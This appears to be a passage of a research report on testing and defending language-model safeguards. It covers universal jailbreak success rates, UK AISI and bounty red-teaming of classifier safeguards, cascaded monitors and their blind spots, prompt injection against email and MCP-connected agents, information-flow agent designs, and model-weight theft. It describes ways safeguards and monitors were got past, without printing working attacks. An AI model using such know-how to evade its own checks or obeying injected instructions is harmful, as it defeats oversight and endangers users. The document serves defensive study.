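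Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The expert's judgement about what to combine raised the success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Judging the answers also took a lot of work. A language model scored them, and members of the team labelled 600 by hand to check its scores. The model missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

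None of the 1,000 randomly drawn combinations worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of working combinations is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But the components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them might still work. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's responses, because running those for every model and request would have cost too much.

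GPT-5.6 did less well against people who adapted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its tests, often within hours. Unlike a real attacker, its testers knew the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and saw immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged.

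These two results are compatible. Timm and colleagues tested the finished product from outside with fixed attacks, while UK AISI used inside knowledge to adapt its attacks to a system that OpenAI was still repairing between rounds. Most real attackers fall in between, with less information than UK AISI but perhaps months to spend. Inside knowledge lets testers find in days what such attackers might take months to find, which is also why researchers test image classifiers with white-box access.

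Such testing also takes work from the developer. For earlier tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off individual protections so the testers could probe the others separately. Few companies would give outsiders this kind of access without agreements, secure systems and engineers to support the testers.

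OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, about what 1,000 processors can do in a month. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month. With the best jailbreak from the automated search, GPT-5.6 solved 10.0% of a set of hacking exercises with the safeguards on, compared with 83.0% when OpenAI turned off the blocking. After OpenAI adjusted the safeguards, the model solved none, but that result applies only to that one jailbreak. OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

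Testers have to start again after each update, because it may fix one weakness and leave or create others. The expert's combinations in Timm and colleagues' work included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new automated searches. Reruns are quick and catch old mistakes, but on their own they are a fixed test set.

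### One safeguard from prototype to production

One of the fullest public records of repeated testing concerns a safeguard that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. It uses safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen the inputs and outputs of the main model and block harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs mostly on artificial examples:

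1. They wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, setting out what the model may and may not help with. It may explain school chemistry, for instance, but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals.
2. A language model wrote requests and answers of both sorts.
3. They multiplied these examples by translating and rewording them, and added attacks that another model had generated.
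4. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second gives a new score after every word fragment, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

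One entry that looked like a complete success resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it. Even a flawless classifier would not have prevented this, so testers have to attack the whole system and not just the model.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In an automated test on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, this version refused over 95%, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The red teamers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show that the more practical version was equally strong.

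A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of their defence against human red-teamers. The first used a pair of classifiers like the earlier ones, one for requests and one for answers. An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question, so the second version replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that sees both. This version was harder to defeat but needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer. The last two versions were mainly attempts to reduce the computation.

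| Version | Main model it protected | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the table means that the production version uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's classifiers, not that it adds 3.5% to the computation needed to run Claude. The 23.7% reported by Sharma and colleagues is an absolute overhead, measured against the main model. If the previous generation in the table had also added 23.7%, the production version would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different systems, and Cunningham and colleagues give no absolute overhead.

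Across the four versions in the table, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, although the production version refuses slightly more than the two before it. On a service with a million requests a day, 0.050% means 500 refusals. The increase of 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 additional refusals a day, comes from the 2025 system, which is not one of these four versions. Some of the refused requests were real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals, meaning legitimate requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks, must be lower than these figures, though nobody has published how much lower.

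Strict safeguards still inconvenience some users. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they get in the way of some legitimate users. The company lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### Why a cheap first screen saves so much

The last two versions in the table screen each exchange in two stages. A cheap classifier looks at everything and passes anything suspicious to a better and more expensive one, which decides whether to refuse. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$, the average cost is

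$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the two-stage version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. That gives

$$C \approx 0.33\,c_2 + 0.10\,c_2 = 0.43\,c_2$$

or less than half the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The table shows a larger saving, from 150 to 27.8, because Anthropic had also moved to newer and more efficient classifiers, which alone cut the cost to a third.

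In this arrangement the first stage accounts for 77% of the total computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe in the production version. The probe uses the many internal numbers that Claude already computes as it writes an answer. It multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high sum indicates harmful content. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

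With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic reaching the second stage, $C$ falls to about $0.055\,c_2$. This is an eighth of its value for the two-stage version, which agrees with the reported saving.

The first screen, a probe, can be wrong often as long as most of its errors are false alarms. It passes on 5.5% of exchanges, but the system refuses only 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives, without the users noticing. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because that exchange never reaches the second stage. The final decision combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the second classifier's, weighted at 45%, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

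OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks the ones that do. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the two models together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

A mail provider could do the same thing with less at stake. A simple filter could handle the 90% of messages that are obviously fine or obviously junk, and a language model could read the rest. If the filter costs 1 unit per message and the language model costs 100, the average cost per message is 11 units instead of 100. Spammers would then try to write messages that look obviously fine to the simple filter.

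### Thirteen weaknesses and then one

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack each version, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The target was now a set of eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
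|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first version to the last, but this drop is based on very few events. The intervals in the last column, which are standard Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts, overlap heavily.

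The Poisson distribution describes how many rare events turn up in a large number of tries when each try has the same small chance. If the average number is $\lambda$, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The production version had one event in 198 thousand attempts. The 95% interval for the average number of events runs from 0.025, which would produce at least one event 2.5% of the time, to 5.57, which would produce one or none 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 events per thousand attempts. The true rate could therefore be higher than the 0.019 measured for the previous generation, or more than a hundred times lower.

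At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts on the production version would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average, and the red-teamers found one. If the two versions were equally weak, the 14 weaknesses found in total would be split at least this favourably to the production version about 15% of the time. Most researchers would not accept that as evidence of a difference.

Together, the three later versions had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. If nothing had improved, a result at least this good would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. So the exchange classifier and its successors are probably stronger than the pair of classifiers they replaced. The counts provide almost no information about whether the production version is stronger than the two-stage one, but they suggest that the large savings in computation didn't come with a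 large loss of security.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because attempts are not independent. One person may make thousands, each building on the last. Red-teamers averaged 114 attempts an hour over the 1,736 hours they spent on the production version, so an attempt was often a small variation on the one before.

The conditions changed between versions too. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the scoring guides, and raised the top prize. These changes, except perhaps the new questions, should have made weaknesses easier to find, which counts in favour of the later versions. But participants also no longer had to use credits to make an attempt. This may have encouraged more careless attempts, which would lower the rate without any improvement in the safeguard.

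The time the red-teamers needed is similarly hard to interpret. Four of the attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the prize programme found an attack that got all eight answers from either of the last two versions. The serious weaknesses in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production version took 30.

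Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme's participants had made 569,000 attempts on this version without finding one. A large number of attempts by one group is therefore weak evidence about what a more skilled or better-equipped group could do, and no statistical interval corrects for this.

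### How long experts need

UK AISI's testers are among the most skilled. In the tests covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, though the time this took varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, an expert defeated one leading system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. A second system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

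That is a 40-fold increase in half a year, but the comparison covers only two systems, in the subject that companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of UK AISI's red team described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model resists jailbreaks for hours on one subject, even if it can be jailbroken in minutes on another.

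Some of this unevenness is sensible. A strict classifier for forbidden biology inconveniences few people, because few have a legitimate reason to ask about it, whereas security staff need many of the same answers as hackers. UK AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort and money companies put into building and testing their defences.

More capable models were not automatically more resistant to attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$).

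The competition was a large test of AI agents, mostly by prompt injection. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attempts, or about 3.3%, got an agent to break its rules. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When the researchers tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules in question within 10 to 100 attempts.

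For an assistant that reads e-mail, 100 attempts is not many. A stranger can send 100 messages in a few seconds and, unlike someone who types jailbreaks into a chat window, has no account for the assistant's developer to close.

By 2026, testers could still break the safeguards in at least one well-defended case within hours, as UK AISI did when it found cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. This doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving since the 7-hour result, because the subject was different, the testers had more inside knowledge, and a newer model may be both better defended and more familiar to the people attacking it.

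### A price for the attacker

Testing can help estimate how long it takes to find a weakness in a safeguard, but it can't establish that the safeguard has none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the 1,736 hours of work on Anthropic's production version. If discoveries occur at random at a steady rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3. We can then say with 95% confidence that people like these testers would need at least about 580 hours (1,736/3) on average to find a universal jailbreak.

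The words "people like these" matter because experts with automated tools can succeed where a prize programme has not, as the two-stage version showed, and presumably at a lower price. A useful test result therefore includes who attacked, what they knew and how much they had to spend.

Timm and colleagues report that finding a universal jailbreak with random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that withstood every combination, they could calculate only a minimum cost. The full range of costs spans a factor of more than a hundred. These figures exclude the cost of developing the search tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

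A jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two of the jailbreaks that had defeated the previous generation of classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, so a criminal who relied on its instructions would often have received wrong ones. Defenders can't depend on this effect, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the hacking exercises with OpenAI's own best jailbreak and the blocking turned off, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak.

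An attacker pays once to find a universal jailbreak and can then use it for many requests or sell it. At $50 an hour, 580 hours of work costs $29,000, or $29 each if a thousand people split the cost. The developer can shorten the time a jailbreak works by watching for new ones and blocking them quickly. The attacker then has to pay to find another, but each fix removes only a weakness that somebody has noticed.

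The mail provider could state its own results in this form. Suppose it hires two specialists, shows them how the filter works, and finds that they need 40 hours to write a message that gets through reliably. If the filter learns to block such a message within a day of first seeing it, a spammer of similar skill has to spend about 40 hours working for each day of delivery. The provider would have to hire the specialists again after the next major change to the filter. A spammer who already knew a trick the specialists had missed could also get through without doing that work.

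## Studies of access control around deployed models

Red-teamers' time is expensive, and a defender needs less of it if fewer strangers can reach the model. The simplest way to keep strangers out is to require a login on the server, but researchers who scanned the internet in 2025 and 2026 found many servers without one.

### Servers without a login

Ollama is a free program for running language models on your own computer. *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search of the internet for Ollama servers by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and the scanning firm Censys. They found 175,108 servers in 130 countries, though far fewer were open at any one time, since 36% turned up only once. About 23,000 servers appeared more than 100 times each and made up roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Almost half of the 175,108 advertised that their model could use tools, for instance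 to run code or query other programs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets a language model connect to servers that offer tools such as a calendar or a customer database. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of the 7,973 servers that gave a valid reply, 40.6% let anyone use their tools, 29.0% required a fixed key, and 30.5% used OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account.

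*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested the behaviour of 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The share of open servers could be lower, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% lacked OAuth but only 41% had no authentication. Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, some of which would let an outsider read files or databases behind the server.

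Many open servers contain nothing worth stealing, and being open doesn't mean they have been attacked. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer system, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses. In Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers found in one run were gone three days later, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments. An open port doesn't prove that a server is running a model, so *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counts a server as exposed only if the software replies and there is evidence of a model.

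According to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026), decoy servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most of these were attempts to map targets for later use.

### How defaults favour the open version

Ollama is safe by default because it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An owner who wants to use the model from a phone or a second office can make it reachable from anywhere by changing one setting. Protecting that connection takes more work, such as setting up a private network or a separate program that checks logins.

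The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required no authentication because its designers had local tools in mind. A revision in March 2025 required OAuth for logins over the web, but Padilla notes that the protocol still makes logins optional for each server. The common hosting services give every new server a public address and don't require a login either. A stranger who connects can request a full list of the server's tools, with instructions for calling them.

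A developer can therefore put a tool server online, connect an assistant to it and see everything work without setting up any access control, because a missing login doesn't make functional tests fail.

Adding a login does not always secure a server. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. On 115 of the servers, the flaws concerned a feature that lets any program register itself as a client. Developers rely on this feature because so many programs connect to MCP servers that registering each one by hand would be impractical. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, the researchers could test only these 119 from start to finish, so the rate among the others may differ.

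### What further layers cost

A login mainly costs engineering time and some inconvenience at sign-up. Other layers take more from the people who use the system.

A query limit slows model extraction. Suppose that copying a model takes a million queries and that each account may send 1,000 a day. An attacker would need almost three years with one account but only ten days with 100. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider checks new accounts. The limit also restricts large customers with good reasons to send many queries, and someone has to review their requests for exceptions.

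Logs take little storage, but they protect a model only if someone reads them. If a service handles a million requests a day and an automatic monitor flags one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 cases a day. At two minutes each, that is 33 hours of work, or more than four full-time jobs.

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by hijacking an agent, but agents commonly start without them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that by default can call any of their tools at any time, even after reading an attacker's text. A simple remedy is to have the model list the tools a task needs before it starts, then remove the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections planted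 in the data. Removing the unneeded tools cut successful injections from 152 to 20. The method needs no hand-written rules, but it fails when the attacker misuses a tool that the task needs.

Developers can also mark which parts of a prompt to trust. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above retrieved documents. It intercepts requests in which a lower-ranked part contains an attempt to override a higher-ranked one. Part of the check looks for suspicious wording, which an adaptive attacker can change.

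Finally, a company can require a person to approve every consequential action, such as a payment or an outgoing message. Products such as GitHub Copilot already include approval prompts. Waiting for approval delays the work, and people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading.

### An agent that can't act on a stranger's instructions

All of these layers leave some chance that an injected instruction gets through. Costa and colleagues designed an agent called FIDES that rules out a large class of such attacks, even if the language model treats everything the attacker writes as true.

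FIDES attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the agent derives new data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new label combines the old ones:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The combination $\sqcup$ always takes the more restrictive option. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

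Suppose that a user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest e-mails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent works like this:

1. The main model, which plans the work, calls the tool that fetches the e-mails.
2. Ordinary software labels the text of the e-mails as untrusted and stores it in a variable. The main model sees the variable's name but not the text.
3. The main model asks a second model to summarise the variable. The second model reads the text but has no tools. Its summary goes into another untrusted variable.
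4. The main model asks to send the contents of that variable to the colleague.
5. A program checks the request against a policy. Only trusted text has influenced the decision to send, so the program allows it.

An e-mail with an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger can't reach the model that makes the decisions. It can still spoil the second model's summary, for instance by getting that model to leave everything out.

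Some tasks depend on what an e-mail says. If a yes or no is enough, such as whether the e-mail proposes a meeting, the second model can read the e-mail and return only that answer, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. If the main model opens the e-mail itself, the policy treats everything it does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data and blocks most consequential actions, though it may allow the agent to send data to people who are already allowed to read it.

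With the policies on, none of AgentDojo's injections succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and found no real breach. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the main model from opening an untrusted variable and continuing.

Running on GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four environments, while FIDES completed 50%. The largest drop was in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had to obey the same policies. The loss of usefulness from CaMeL, a related design by Debenedetti and colleagues, depended heavily on the model, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, put it at between 3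 and 32 percentage points.

### Counting approvals as well as failures

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. It sets an agent that must finish without help against an unprotected agent that no careful company would leave unsupervised. They therefore let both kinds of agent ask a person for approval and counted how often they needed it.

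They also built a successor, Prudentia, which tells the main model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia also makes the model justify opening an untrusted variable, and can ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an e-mail contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. But one careless decision then lets through everything in the e-mail.

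These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column counts approvals over all the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Tasks completed without any | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, approval only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
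| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Even with its restrictions, Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no human approvals as the basic agent did with 52. But with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 61.4% of tasks even with approvals, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

Prudentia takes more computation. Kolluri and colleagues could estimate the price only for GPT-4o, where a basic agent with label checks cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task, FIDES 1.5 to 3.3, and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3. On average, Prudentia cost four cents more than the basic agent, which would pay an employee earning $30 an hour for about five seconds. Prudentia also took about twice as many turns as the basic agent, so users would wait longer. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

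On a second benchmark, in which agents vote or comment on web pages, injections hijacked the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the website and the model. Prudentia resisted all of them without needing any approvals. These tasks suit the design particularly well, because an agent can post a comment without reading strangers' text on the page.

For this guarantee, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person reviewing an action would recognise and stop an attack. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy. But an agent that connects to an unknown MCP server reads that server's tool descriptions as trusted text, so an attacker who controls the server can put instructions in them.

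### Writing and maintaining the rules

Someone has to supply the labels and policies. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers that label the tools' data, and applied three general policies. They based the labels on the benchmark's attacks, marking a kind of data as untrusted if any planted injection used it. A company would have to choose labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

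Most companies have written rules for their staff, such as "send money only to known recipients". Yu and colleagues tried to turn such rules automatically into ones that software can enforce. A language model proposes the rules, and ordinary software checks them against the list of available tools. The resulting gate allows or blocks each tool call within microseconds, without consulting a language model. When they instead had a language model check each action that would change something, as another team had proposed, simulated conversations took 74% longer.

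The proposed rules were often unusable. The model turned a policy that agents must authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Another rule would have required the user's permission just to check a flight's status. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because they could not have worked. Some faulty rules pass this kind of check, so Yu and colleagues also replayed old conversations through the gate. In a trial domain, this exposed a rule that would have refused 96% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had gone well.

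On simulated airline conversations, the finished gate cut the share of policy-breaking calls from 66.3% to 2.6%, counting only calls that changed something. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they compared it with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes new permissions for every task:

| Banking agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 46.5% | 79.2% |
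| Progent, automatic version | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 banking tasks, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. Yu and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves and chose the model. But they explain Progent's failures convincingly. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't name an account, so a permission based on it can't restrict which account gets the money, and the attacker's account number is accepted. NOMOS enforces a standing rule that money may go only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. The same rule blocks a genuine bill from a new supplier if the account number appears only on the bill. NOMOS also allowed the agent to send an injected payment to an old payee in 8 of 288 cases, which did not count as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker.

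A company that uses such a gate still has to write the policy, decide how to handle new suppliers, and recheck the rules whenever it adds a tool.

### The case for securing the system, and its limits

Lohn, and Raff and colleagues, advise companies to rely more on the system around a model than on the model itself. The principles, which are much older than language models, are to check every access, keep the protective mechanism small enough to verify, and give each component only the rights it needs. The case for relying on the surrounding system is stronger with language models, because their own defences have done badly against adaptive attackers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends more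 limited agents, in which untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action.

One objection to access control is that a language model often has no clear boundary to enforce. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an ordinary program has a known function, so its developer can work out which rights it needs. A language model can perform almost any function, and the user who decides what it does next may know nothing about security. Instructions and data also arrive in the same text. When a user tells an agent to pay an attached bill, the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in the bill. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as this kind, where the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of its office tasks. A label recording that the bill came from outside can't show whether the account number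 is genuine.

*INFUSE* (2026) provides evidence for the objection. In tests with several models, versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to command-line agents did not clearly reduce the success of prompt injections, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Only a model trained to resist injections did measurably better. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations. A command line is probably a hard case, because the same tool can read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger, so a rule about the whole tool is either too loose or too strict.

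*ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes training the model instead, adds that system-level defences need elaborate policies and substantially raise the cost of deployment. The available figures give little support for a large financial cost, since Prudentia added about four cents per task and NOMOS added no language model calls. The larger burdens are writing rules and having work refused, and they depend on how varied the agent's tasks are. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, so removing that ability doesn't affect its user. An assistant that must handle whatever arrives in the inbox needs nearly all its tools, and a strict policy would block much of its work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* recommends narrow permissions together with better separation of instructions from data, and the *INFUSE* results suggest that some agents will also need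 a more robust model.

### Protecting the model from theft

Logins, query limits and policies don't restrain an attacker who has copied a model's weights, the file that contains its learned parameters. The attacker can run the model elsewhere without any safeguards and has white-box access to it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

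RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should usually stop. The table's measures for the highest level come from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary standard that a non-profit task force published in March 2026.

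| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, access logs, a commercial cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people, limits on queries |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, no personal devices nearby |
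| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | No connection to outside networks, buildings modelled on those for classified information |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can get most of SL1 by using modern cloud services and configuring them properly, and RAND advises against inventing anything at this stage. SL2 mostly requires applying well-known good practice everywhere. From SL3 upwards, the company has to assume the attacker may be an employee or know of flaws the company doesn't, so it needs independent layers of protection. A mail provider would probably stop at SL2 for its spam filter, because RAND's higher levels are for models whose theft could threaten public safety.

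The hardware limit on connection speed at SL4 relies on the size of the largest models, which take up terabytes. A thief can copy two terabytes in under five hours at one gigabit per second, but needs about six months at one megabit per second. The slower connection can still carry 125,000 characters of text a second.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to one by 1,000 people who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. RAND warns against judging security by the cost of a single attack, because state agencies reuse the tools they develop, which makes each further attack much cheaper.

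The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a company will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Most of the wait is for buildings and chips. Makers of commercial AI chips don't design the chips' security features to withstand someone with physical access, and changing a chip's design takes years. SL5 would also slow research. Each set of machines that holds the weights would have to be in one building, and large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Staff would need extensive vetting and could not work alone in the most sensitive areas.

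Companies may be unable to solve two problems, however much they spend. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security. The second problem is that training data has to come from outside. The draft requires companies to screen it for poisoning but, according to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect skilled attempts, so even a company that seals its building still needs a more robust model.

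Companies appear to be a long way from this level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk for FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving on to SL3, but stressed that none of them says so publicly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods companies use to improve their models. These may be harder to protect than the weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

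## Surveys of companies and records of attacks

Few companies publish how well they protect their models, so researchers have asked the people who build and defend them. Other researchers have collected accounts of attacks on systems in use. Both kinds of evidence are less exact than experiments, but experiments can't establish whether companies do the extra work of securing their models or whether attackers give them a reason to.

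### Interviews and surveys from 2020 to 2022

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to a developer of machine learning models and to whoever was responsible for security. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. Raff and colleagues cite this result as six companies willing to dedicate staff to building robust models, which is narrower than what the interviewers reported, because staff assigned to the problem might work on access control or monitoring instead.

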